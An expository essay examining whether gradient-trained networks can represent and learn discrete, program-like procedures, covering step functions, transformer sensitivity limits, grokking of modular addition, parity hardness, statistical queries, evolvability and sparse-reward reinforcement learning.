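By the classical universal approximation theorem, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any margin of error, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin everywhere in the region. The theorem doesn't cover functions with jumps, and no continuous function can stay within every margin of a function with a jump. Suppose the target is 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise, and the network outputs y at x = 0. Its error is |1 − y| at zero and almost |y| just to the left, where its output is still almost y. Whatever y is, at least one of |y| and |1 − y| is a half or more.

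The average error, on the other hand, can be as small as anyone likes. Two rectified linear units make a ramp:

f(x) = ReLU(x/w + ½) − ReLU(x/w − ½),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The output is 0 up to x = −w/2, rises in a straight line, and stays at 1 from x = w/2 onwards. The gap between the ramp and the step consists of two thin triangles with a total area of w/4. If w is 0.01 and x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the network is exactly right on 99.5 per cent of inputs, and its average error is 0.00125. Whether the remaining strip matters depends on how often the agent finds itself there. A robot working at the edge of a table would be in it a lot.

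Many of the problems that seem most hostile to smooth methods have no such strip. A jump needs inputs that are arbitrarily close together but have different correct outputs, and two different sentences or chess positions are never arbitrarily close. A continuous function can pass exactly through any set of separate points. The logic gate NAND, for example, outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. When x and y are each 0 or 1, a single rectified linear unit computes it without error:

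NAND(x, y) = 1 − ReLU(x + y − 1).

NAND gates are enough to build any digital circuit, so a network can reproduce any such circuit exactly, with about one unit per gate. A program that runs for a limited number of steps on inputs of limited size is equivalent to such a circuit. This includes a proof checker, one of Ok's examples, if the proofs have a maximum length. Chollet's argument that networks can't express certain programs because their layers are continuous therefore fails for all programs of this kind, and an efficient program doesn't need an impractically large network.

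Most systems end with a discrete choice. A language model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the system takes the most probable token or draws one at random using those probabilities. A robot can choose its actions the same way. Suppose a pillar stands in its path, and x is the robot's distance to the left of the pillar's centre, with negative values to the right. If the score is 10x for passing on the left and −10x for passing on the right, both scores change smoothly with x, but the higher-scoring action switches at exactly x = 0. The robot can then pick one side instead of averaging the two directions, which would steer it into the pillar.

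If the robot samples its direction at random instead, the odds are nearly even near the centre, with a 55 per cent chance of going left at x = 0.01, and the choice is almost certain further out. The probabilities still vary smoothly with the weights, which is all that the score-function estimator needs. In a language model, the chosen token is also fed back as input, so later steps receive an exact 7 even if the calculation that produced it was slightly off.

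### Long inputs and a fixed number of layers

The NAND construction allows a different network for each input length, but a language model uses the same weights for prompts of every length and puts each token through the same number of layers however hard the question is. Nearly all language models are transformers, whose attention layers process each token by taking a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it. In an average over 1,000 tokens, any one token usually has little effect.

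*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) formalizes and proves this intuition. For any tolerance ε, there is a fraction δ that works for prompts of every length: if two prompts of equal length end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction δ of their tokens, the model's output probabilities differ by at most ε. The theorem assumes a transformer in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, with a fixed number of layers, continuous functions within each layer, and bounded position encodings (the numbers that represent each token's position). Most standard designs meet these conditions.

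As a result, no transformer of this type can keep predicting both of these simple sequences correctly and confidently as they grow: all zeros, and 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and so on, with one more zero in each gap. The ones become so rare that the sequences eventually differ in less than any given fraction of places. No single transformer of this type can learn every repeating pattern either. For example, if δ is 0.01, a pattern with a single 1 in every 200 symbols is too close to the all-zero sequence for the model to learn both. A different transformer could learn that pair, and for any finite collection of repeating patterns, some transformer can learn them all.

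Pasten and colleagues count a prediction as confident only if the correct symbol beats its nearest rival by a margin that doesn't shrink as the prompt gets longer. A transformer with a shrinking margin could in principle still pick the right symbol every time. The theorem also doesn't apply to transformers that use unbounded position encodings or sharpen attention in proportion to the logarithm of the prompt's length.

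The theorem gives no value of δ for any real model, so only experiments can show whether it matters at ordinary lengths. Pasten and colleagues took 100 short Python functions, introduced a syntax error into each by changing one token, and asked models whether the code would compile. Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer in 21 per cent of cases, while phi-4 never did. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family were more sensitive than smaller ones. All of these models are small by 2026 standards.

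Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer, lets the model do more calculation on longer problems, because each token it writes takes another pass through all the layers. A fixed number of extra steps is equivalent to adding layers, so the theoretical limit still holds, but its proof fails once the number of steps can grow with the input. Other researchers have proved that transformers with unlimited chain of thought are Turing complete, meaning that they can run any program given enough time and memory. According to Pasten and colleagues, however, none of those proofs covers softmax attention combined with bounded position encodings. The limit therefore applies to a network without chain of thought, but nobody has yet proved whether there is also a limit for search that a network learns to carry out in its chain of thought.

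### Does next-token prediction lose the logic?

Ok's complaint about smooth substitutes extends to next-token prediction, which Ok blames for language models' hallucinations and self-contradictions.

The loss for one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This loss is smooth in the weights, but minimizing it still requires sharp distinctions where the text has them. If only "37" can follow in some context, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "37" a probability of 1 and everything else 0. The objective therefore preserves logical structure but gives it little weight. Raising the probability of the decisive token in a 1,000-token proof from 0.5 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.69 on that token, but by only 0.0007 averaged over the proof. An even split between "big" and "large" adds as much to the loss as an even split between "valid"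 and "invalid". Human writing also contains mistakes, which a good predictor of text has to predict too.

How much consistency current models have lost is something that Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured directly. They wrote 136 families of elementary questions, each with four versions of the same problem, and had 18 models answer every version six times. Their strictest score is the chance that a model gets all of 16 answers right, four to each version. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time on single answers and 92.4 per cent on the strict score. The top five models averaged 85.8 per cent on the strict score, and the weakest of the 18 managed 18.6. The scores also vary by type of question:

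| Model | Maths and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46.5% | 17.2% | 5.7% | 4.1% |

Models usually did best on symbolic tasks, which should have been the worst affected if training on a smooth objective had destroyed logical structure. About 73 per cent of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting overlapping objects. In 2017, Chollet had named perception as deep learning's great success and reasoning as its weakness. The reasoning column covers only 18 families, though, and the scores in every column are artificially low because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly.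 Individual people working without tools answered 90.8 per cent of the original versions correctly.

Some of the errors do look like what Ok describes. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known form of a puzzle and ignored the altered detail, or accepted a false premise. In another 42 of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. The smallest models accounted for 111 of the 132 slips in simple text procedures. Claude Fable's strict score rose from 49.7 per cent in version 5.1 to 73.7 per cent in version 5.2, so the method's unreliability isn't fixed. But companies also train these models with rewards for correct answers, so the results can't show that next-token prediction is enough by itself.

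Written reasoning improved scores, as the argument about fixed depth would suggest. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score on maths and algorithms fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent, while its score on vision fell only from 69.9 to 66.8. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 44.7 per cent overall with plenty of reasoning and 8.0 per cent with none. Even on easy questions, then, the network is much less reliable without written reasoning.

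### An algorithm that gradient descent found

Researchers have most fully explained how a network comes to contain a discrete procedure in the case of a tiny transformer. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add numbers modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all its training pairs right while failing on the others, which means that it had memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

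Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what the network was doing. It turns each number into an angle, as on a clock face, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. The number 100 is 100/113 of a turn, or about 319 degrees, and 50 is about 159 degrees. The network combines the two using the school formula

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and its counterpart for the sine. The total is 478 degrees, which is the same direction as 118 degrees, the angle for 37. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is correct.

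The k in that formula sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. With k = 1, the answers 37 and 38 would have almost identical scores, since their angles differ by only 3 degrees. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer one too high scores about −2.

In addition modulo 113, the answer drops from 112 to 0 when the sum reaches 113. This is a jump on a number line, but arranging the numbers on a circle removes it, because 112 and 0 become neighbours. Ok calls smooth representations a lossy filter, but this one keeps all the information that matters.

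To test their account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's calculation, and performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies improved it slightly. They also found that the sudden leap in accuracy came from small, gradual changes in the weights. The network first memorised, then slowly built up the circular method while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low, and the leap came when the memorised answers faded. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, drove this last phase, and without such a penalty the network didn't grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes the process as a competition between two circuits, one of which achieves more with smaller weights.

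In a second example, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a one-layer transformer learned to multiply modulo 113 by turning the problem into addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113. For example, 81 is 3⁴, 7 is 3⁸, and their product is 3¹², which is 2. The network can therefore multiply by adding exponents, which it can do on circles as before.

Both networks are toy models, and researchers have rarely recovered a complete algorithm from a larger network. Training can also produce methods other than the circular one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings led to different circuits for the same task.

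### Is deep learning a search for programs?

Zach Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* generalises from cases like these. It proposes that deep learning works because gradient descent in effect searches for simple programs, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. Furman compares this to Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer could carry it out in full. If Furman is right, Chollet's contrast between geometry and programs is false.

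One reader of the essay, who had done a doctorate in a program synthesis lab, thought its thesis was close to trivial, arguing that a program is just an elaborate curve and learning one is "generalized curve-fitting". Furman replied that fitting a polynomial is also curve-fitting, but nobody would expect it to discover an algorithm, so we still need to explain why gradient descent on a deep network does.

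Another reader argued that "simple programs" should be "simple functions". The reader reasoned that all networks of a given design have the same number of weights, so as programs they are equally long, and that how well a network handles new cases depends only on the function it computes. Furman answered that two networks can compute the same function by different methods and then respond differently to further training, because their gradients differ. That seems right, but it relies on the idea of an "effective program" inside a network, which Furman concedes nobody has made precise. The same reader pointed out that architecture and training on altered copies of the data both affect how well networks handle new cases, which suggests that a bias towards simplicity does not fully explain it.

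The most damaging objection to this way of refuting Ok is that gradient descent sometimes fails to find a short program that exists. Parity, which depends on whether a string contains an odd number of ones, is a standard example. Furman added pseudorandom functions, which are short programs whose output looks random. An engineer could write one directly into a network's weights, so the network can represent it. But no learning method that runs in a reasonable time can find it from examples, because such a method would also break the cryptography that relies on these functions. This barrier applies equally to evolutionary search and gradient descent.

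Chollet's first post allowed for cases like this. It claims that no practical network exists for most programs, and adds that "even if there exists one, it may not be learnable". In *The future of deep learning*, Chollet puts more emphasis on training, predicting that models will become more like programs and that developing them "will require more than backpropagation". Chollet lists genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and certain reinforcement learning methods as candidates, with gradient descent still used for the differentiable parts. This version of the argument places the obstacle in the learning process, so proofs about what networks can represent cannot remove it.

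## Problems on which the gradient carries almost no information

Chollet doubts that training would find a suitable network. The best theoretical support for this doubt comes from problems where the gradient of the loss is almost the same whatever the correct answer is. The standard example is random parity. Its loss is differentiable, so this isn't the difficulty that premise 2 describes. The results below concern how a network learns its weights from examples, and they don't limit what a trained network can then work out by reasoning or running a program.

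### A hidden subset of bits

Suppose someone secretly chooses some of the d positions in a string of bits (zeros and ones) and shows a learner random strings with labels. The label is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones in the secret positions, and 0 otherwise. If d is 3 and the secret positions are the first and third, 110 is labeled 1 and 111 is labeled 0. The learner has to predict the labels of new strings. Each position is either secret or not, so there are 2^d possible sets of secret positions.

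Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained small networks to compute parities of d-bit strings. Each network had one hidden layer of 10d rectified linear units, which they proved is enough to represent every parity. But accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

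The task is hard only because the subset is unknown. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable recurrent network can solve it if the designer knows that the subset includes every bit.

### Why the gradient barely depends on the answer

A larger network wouldn't have helped much, because the theorem that explains the failure applies to every architecture:

Var(H, F, w) ≤ G(w)² / |H|.

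H is the set of possible targets, here the 2^d parities, and |H| is their number. F is the loss averaged over all inputs, and w is the network's weights. Var is the average squared distance between the gradient for one target and the mean gradient over all targets, so it measures how much the gradient depends on which target is correct. G(w) is an upper limit on the typical size of the slopes of the network's output and doesn't depend on the target. The theorem requires the targets to be uncorrelated with one another and the loss to be squared error or a common type of classification loss.

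The proof for squared error is short. Let p(x) be the network's output for input x, h(x) the correct label written as +1 or −1, and g(x) the list of slopes of the output, one per weight. The gradient of the average loss is

∇F = E[p(x) g(x)] − E[h(x) g(x)],

where E is the average over all inputs. Only the second term involves the target. For each weight, it is the correlation between the target and that weight's slope.

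Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. For example, the parity of the first bit agrees with the parity of the first two bits whenever the second bit is 0. Zero correlation corresponds to a right angle in geometry, so the 2^d parities behave like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, a stick's squared shadows on perpendicular axes add up to at most its squared length. A stick one metre long can have a long shadow on a few axes, but with a billion axes the average squared shadow is at most a billionth of a square metre. The list of slopes for one weight behaves like such a stick, and its shadow on each axis is its correlation with that parity. Adding up this bound over all the weights gives the theorem.

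The square root of the bound is the typical size of the signal. It is at most about G/32,768 for d = 30 and about G/1,000,000,000 for d = 60. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps roughly seven significant digits, so rounding alone would usually hide the signal for d = 60. The signal for d = 30 would survive rounding, but there is also sampling error. A gradient averaged over n random examples is typically off by about G/√n, so reducing this error to the size of the signal takes about 2³⁰ examples for a single step, as many as there are different strings.

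The theorem describes one gradient at one setting of the weights, but training takes many steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to a whole run by assuming that every gradient has an error much smaller than a computer's rounding error. Any gradient method then needs a number of steps that grows exponentially. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, note that a later theorem of this type holds only for certain errors chosen by an adversary. Real rounding errors may be less harmful, so the proof is a little weaker than it sounds, although training failed in the experiment without any adversary.

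The theorem assumes that the loss is differentiable, and the argument doesn't depend on jumps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also cite a 2016 result by Shamir about targets such as the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs, with secret weights. Both the target and the input distribution can be smooth, but the gradient signal still shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs and the size of the secret weights grow.

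In another experiment in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, the output passes through a staircase function, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used an existing rule that treats the staircase's slope as 1 when computing the update. This worked better than the alternatives they tried, including a smooth approximation to the staircase. No such change to the formula would make a secret parity learnable, because the average gradient contains almost no information about it.

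### Solving the same problem with algebra

Parity is easy for a method that looks at individual examples. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be 1 if the corresponding position is in the secret subset and 0 otherwise. The string 110 with label 1 means that v₁ + v₂ is odd. The string 011 with label 1 means that v₂ + v₃ is odd, and 111 with label 0 means that v₁ + v₂ + v₃ is even. Since v₁ + v₂ is odd and adding v₃ makes the sum even, v₃ is 1. Then v₂ is 0 and v₁ is 1, so the secret positions are the first and third.

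This is Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, except that the arithmetic records only whether each number is odd or even. It needs slightly more than d examples, because some equations may follow from others. Ten extra examples reduce the chance of failure to less than one in a thousand. The method takes about d³ operations, or 216,000 for d = 60, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

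Gaussian elimination solves this problem efficiently without gradients, while gradient descent on an ordinary network fails. But Gaussian elimination isn't a search either, since it never proposes a candidate subset and tests it. A search that scored candidate subsets by their accuracy would do very badly, because every wrong subset predicts exactly half the labels correctly.

### Averages and single examples

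The difference between the two methods can be described precisely using statistical queries, which Michael Kearns introduced to design algorithms that tolerate noise. In a statistical query, the learner specifies a quantity it could calculate from one labelled example, such as whether the first bit equals the label, and a tolerance τ. It receives the average of that quantity over all examples, accurate to within τ, but never sees the individual examples. In a correlational statistical query, which is narrower, the learner can only propose a function and find out how well it agrees with the target on average.

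According to Reyzin's 2020 survey, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, statistical query learners need at least (2^d τ² − 1)/2 queries to learn a random parity on d bits even slightly better than chance, where τ is the tolerance of each query. With a tolerance of 0.01, which takes on the order of 10,000 examples per query, that is about 54,000 queries for d = 30 and 58 trillion for d = 60.

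Gradient descent on the average loss is a statistical-query method because each component of the gradient is an average over examples. Most other learning methods are too, including simulated annealing, a search technique that uses no gradients. Reyzin lists only a few exceptions, including Gaussian elimination and hashing. The limit therefore affects far more than deep learning. It is also less of a problem than one might expect, because virtually every class of functions that researchers know how to learn efficiently can also be learned from statistical queries. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (Anagnostides, Gouleakis and Marashian, 2020) names parities as a notable exception.

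Stochastic gradient descent, the version used in practice, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. If it uses one example per step, each update depends on that example's exact bits and label and so keeps the information that averaging destroys. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that a network can use this information. If some algorithm can learn a family of targets from examples in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), as one can for parities, then some network of polynomial size can learn the family almost as accurately by stochastic gradient descent, also in polynomial time.

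Abbe and Sandon construct a network whose initial weights already encode a learning algorithm, and the gradient updates carry out its steps and store its intermediate results. These weights can be chosen without knowing the target, and a single choice can work for every family of targets that is learnable within a given limit on time and examples. The construction also tolerates a small amount of noise in the updates.

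They proved that gradient descent on the full average, by contrast, fails to learn parities of n bits in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps when its updates contain random noise, for all sufficiently large n. The noise can be exponentially small. If 1,000 bits is large enough, learning would take more than 10³⁰ steps. Because the noise is random, this result also avoids the objection about adversarial errors.

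Abbe and Sandon's positive theorem rules out a general proof that gradient-trained networks can't learn things that other algorithms can. A proof of such a limit has to add a condition, such as random starting weights, large batches or limited precision. Premise 2 has no such condition, so it is false as a claim about all gradient learning, even for parity.

Its practical value is small, because engineers normally do train under those conditions, with random starting weights, averaging over many examples and heavy rounding. Anyone who could build the special starting point could also run the algorithm it encodes, and Abbe and Sandon concede that there may be "no obvious reason" to do otherwise. They also show that larger random changes to the starting weights and updates make training fail again.

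The amount of averaging a gradient method can tolerate depends on its numerical precision. Each example in a batch of b contributes 1/b of its gradient to the average, so the arithmetic must be precise enough to preserve that contribution. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves that gradient descent can imitate any learner that uses examples if the precision is fine enough for the batch size, but is no better than statistical queries if the rounding is too coarse. Averaging over more examples can therefore make parity harder for a gradient method to learn, a strange consequence that Kim and Suzuki also note.

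### Teaching the intermediate steps

Kim and Suzuki found a less artificial way to make parity learnable. They broke the calculation into steps and trained a one-layer transformer on the result of each step. If eight of 16 bits are secret, the model first computes the parity of each of four pairs of secret bits, then combines the four results into two, and those two into the answer. It outputs each result before computing the next, as a language model does in a chain of thought.

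The gradient is informative at each step because there are far fewer possibilities to tell apart. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 secret bits out of 64, but only 2,016 ways to choose two. In the formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, this raises the upper limit on the signal from about G/1,350,000,000 to G/45. Kim and Suzuki proved that one gradient update is enough if the model is given the correct earlier results while it learns each step. If it has to use its own earlier results, it needs log₂ k updates for k secret bits, so five for 32. This second method includes a check that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones give useful results.

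They tested four versions on 64-bit strings, using 100,000 examples and gradient descent on the full average. These were the outcomes with 32 secret bits:

| Training method | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Final answer only | Made no progress |
| Intermediate results, with the model using its own earlier ones | Improved on the early steps but never beat guessing on the answer |
| Intermediate results, with the correct earlier ones supplied | Solved the task |
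| Intermediate results, with the model using its own earlier ones and the consistency check | Solved the task |

The first version also wrote intermediate values, but its training didn't reward it for getting them right. Replacing it with a multi-layer transformer didn't help. Being able to compute intermediate values was therefore not enough without training on them, and as the second version shows, even that training can fail when early mistakes spread to later steps.

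Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a similar pattern with images in 2017. Each input was a set of k images of a line, and the label was whether the number of lines sloping in a given direction was odd or even. Networks trained on this label alone learned much more slowly as k increased, and when k was large enough they made no progress in 20,000 steps. Networks that also received the slope of each line learned the task in 2,500 steps.

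The intermediate results reveal the secret subset to Kim and Suzuki's model. Whoever labels a pair of secret bits must already know that both belong to the subset, so the model doesn't discover anything its teacher didn't know. Their theorem is therefore about learning to carry out a known procedure. But a great deal of human knowledge comes in this form. Textbooks contain worked solutions, programmers write comments and tests, and mathematicians publish lemmas as well as theorems. A language model trained on such material gets many intermediate results that other people have already found.

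Partial help can also be enough to make a problem learnable. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), the work needed to learn a parity of k secret bits from statistical queries grows roughly as d^k, so learning a parity of two or three bits is feasible but learning one of 30 is not. Revealing one secret bit reduces a three-bit problem to a two-bit one. If nobody can supply any of the steps, a learner rewarded only for final answers still faces the original difficulty, as well as the separate problem of rare rewards.

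### Evolution has the same weakness

Premise 4, that gradient-free search doesn't share the limits of gradient learning, is false for parity. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of evolution that treats an organism as a function that responds to its surroundings, such as a circuit that decides how much of an enzyme to make. An ideal function f gives the best response f(x) to every situation x. An organism's performance is the average of f(x)r(x) over situations, where r(x) is its own response and both responses are written as +1 or −1. A perfect organism scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.

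In each generation, a mutation procedure produces a limited number of variants, and the model estimates each one's performance on a sample of situations. If any variants outperform their parent by more than a set margin, one of them becomes the next parent. Otherwise, the next parent is one that performs about as well as the current parent. A class of functions is evolvable if some mutation procedure reliably gets close to the ideal function from any starting point, with a polynomial population size and a polynomial number of generations.

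Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that this model of evolution can learn exactly what is learnable with correlational statistical queries. One direction is immediate, since measuring an organism's performance is the same as asking how well a proposed function agrees with the target. For the other direction, Feldman designed mutations whose success or failure reveals the answer to any correlational query. *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) restates the theorem and credits Valiant with observing that parities are not evolvable, even when all inputs are equally likely.

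With 30 bits, an organism that has the right subset scores 1. An organism that is wrong about just one of the 30 positions scores 0, the same as one with a randomly chosen subset. Selection therefore cannot favour near misses, and the population can only search at random, with about a one in a billion chance of finding the answer on each guess.

Changing the details of the model of evolution doesn't make parity learnable. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, gives organisms graded responses and measures their performance by squared error. This version of evolution can learn anything that is learnable from general statistical queries, which is more than before but still excludes parity. According to Reyzin, sexual reproduction is equivalent to making many correlational queries in parallel. It can save generations,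 but it provides no new kind of information.

These theorems concern evolution that has to find the secret subset itself. Evolution also produced humans, who can solve parity by applying algebra to individual examples. Similarly, gradient descent could fail to learn a particular parity but still produce a model that can solve parities in general. The limit applies only to what either process learns directly from average scores.

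A language model that proposes whole programs falls outside Valiant's model for a related reason. In that model, the mutation procedure has no access to the examples, which affect evolution only through performance scores. A language model can have the examples in its prompt, and it has learned about Gaussian elimination from its training text. Given 70 labelled strings of 60 bits and a hint that the labels are a parity of some of the bits, it could write the elimination program without first finding a series of slightly better programs. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) discusses using language models to propose programs for problems on which gradient training would need exponentially many examples. The advantage comes from the examples and the prior knowledge. A language model given only the accuracy of each subset it proposed would have no more useful information than random mutation.

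### How often do real tasks resemble random parity?

In most useful tasks, unlike parity, a partly correct solution gets some credit. Suppose 31 people vote yes or no at random and the label is the majority's choice. Anyone who knows a single vote can predict the result with about 57 per cent accuracy, and further votes improve the prediction. If the label is instead the parity of the 31 votes, someone who knows 30 of them is still right only half the time. A learner can therefore find the relevant votes one by one when the label is the majority, but has to find them all at once when it is the parity.

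Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, conclude that any explanation of deep learning's success that would apply equally to all targets must be wrong, because networks can represent parity but can't learn it efficiently. Practical targets must have some property that the hardest ones lack. One candidate, from earlier work that they cite, is that each part of the solution correlates with the final answer, as in the voting example. Nobody has a complete account of this property, so one can't tell just by inspecting a new task whether gradient descent will succeed on it.

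Furman and colleagues also studied the difficulty as a landscape, in which position represents the model's weights and height represents the loss. They used tree tensor networks, which can represent parity but are easier to analyse than neural networks. They proved that, under certain conditions, these models have no valleys above the lowest level where training could get stuck, even for parity. The difficulty comes from saddle points, where the ground is level but a way down exists. At an ordinary saddle, the loss falls with the square of the distance moved, so moving 0.1 lowers it by something like 0.01. For a half-learned parity of 30 bits, the fall depends on at least the fifteenth power, so the same move would lower the loss by something like 10⁻¹⁵. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had denied that saddle points caused the failures in their experiments. The two accounts are closer than they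 appear, since both describe ground so flat that training has almost no slope to follow, but the newer one concerns a simplified model and may not carry over to neural networks.

Some natural problems may share parity's structure. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) applies the same type of argument to probability distributions from physics in which a constraint on all the bits together can't be detected from any smaller group of them. Its proof assumes that every rearranged version of such a distribution is equally hard for a randomly initialised network to learn. Decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, are another case. Some of them encode a parity of a few variables, and Reyzin reports that the class as a whole isn't efficiently learnable from statistical queries. But researchers don't know any other efficient way to learn decision trees either,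 so they don't show that gradient learning is at a disadvantage.

Cryptography is the clear case, because cryptographers deliberately design ciphers to give no sign that a guessed key is nearly right. Parity becomes useful in cryptography once a fraction of the labels are wrong. Gaussian elimination combines equations, so a single false one can ruin the result. If one label in ten is false, the chance that 60 random labels are all correct is 0.9⁶⁰, or about one in 550, and for 300 labels it is about one in 50 trillion. The best general algorithm that Reyzin describes takes 2^(O(n/log n)) time for n bits, only slightly better than exponential. Researchers widely believe, but have not proved, that no efficient algorithm exists, and *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) uses this as a standard assumption in its proofs. Even when the learner knows that only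 k of the bits matter, no known method does fundamentally better than trying the possible subsets of that size, according to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025).

If the conjecture is true, noisy parity is hard for every learner, including humans, as are the pseudorandom functions in Furman's essay. It then can't count against one route to superintelligence in particular, since a system can outperform the best humans without doing what no efficient method can do. Parity without noise is hard for gradient descent but not for some other methods, though a system that can write and run a short program doesn't need to learn it by gradient descent. Stronger evidence against gradient learning would be a task that people learn well even though partial solutions earn no credit and nobody has written down the intermediate steps. Some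 scientific discoveries might qualify, if a theory explains nothing until it is complete. However, scientists usually have other evidence that they are getting closer, such as a simpler case that works or an experiment that rules out a rival theory.

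## Learning when success is rare

In many tasks, a learner earns no reward until it gets everything right. The expected reward still has a gradient, because the score-function identity holds no matter how rare the reward is, but the gradient may be too small to detect in any practical number of attempts. Ok lists delayed and sparse feedback among the traits of a non-differentiable world. Such feedback is the strongest support for the weaker reading of premise 2, on which gradients exist but take too many attempts to estimate.

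### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each a choice between a right and a wrong option. The reward is 1 if all 20 choices are right and 0 otherwise. A single weight w sets the probability p of getting each step right, through the logistic function. The expected reward is p²⁰, and its slope with respect to w is

20 p²⁰ (1 − p).

| Chance of getting a step right | Attempts per success | Slope |
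| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | about 1,050,000 | 0.0000095 |
| 0.8 | about 87 | 0.046 |
| 0.95 | about 2.8 | 0.36 |

A larger step size could make up for a small slope, but the agent has to estimate the slope from its own attempts. If none of them succeeds, every sample of the gradient is zero. In 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about one in a thousand when p is 0.5, while about 360 attempts succeed when p is 0.95.

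Delay also makes it hard to work out which choices earned the reward, a problem known as credit assignment. Suppose each step had its own weight and only the seventh step mattered. A successful attempt would still reinforce all 20 choices. The 19 irrelevant ones would appear just as often in failures, so their effects would cancel on average, but averaging out the noise would take many attempts.

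### What pretraining changes

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Pretraining uses no reward, so it doesn't matter how rarely the model would succeed by itself. If the text contains a correct solution to the 20-step task, the loss for each step is −log p, and its slope is −(1 − p), or −0.5 at the start. The model gets this feedback on step 12 even if it would have got step 11 wrong, because the text supplies the correct step 11.

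Pretraining can therefore raise p from 0.5 to about 0.95 using slopes that are easy to measure. The slope of the expected reward is then about 38,000 times larger than it was at 0.5, and reinforcement learning becomes practical.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this head start both helps and limits training. There are so many possible texts that a model starting from scratch would almost never earn a reward, whereas a pretrained model writes mostly sensible attempts. But an attempt that departs from what the model learned in pretraining is usually nonsense and earns nothing, so training tends to keep the model close to its pretrained behavior.

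A superintelligence would have to solve problems whose solutions appear in no text. Pretraining may still help if a solution consists of familiar steps in a new order, but it doesn't help with a step the model would almost never write.

### Right-or-wrong rewards for language models

After pretraining, developers can train a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs tests on the model's code, and returns 1 or 0. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an improvement on earlier training that needed human feedback.

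A common algorithm for it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm gives each attempt an advantage,

A = (r − r̄)/s,

where r is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's mean reward and s is the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. An update then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. These are the values for a group of eight:

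| Successes in the group | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

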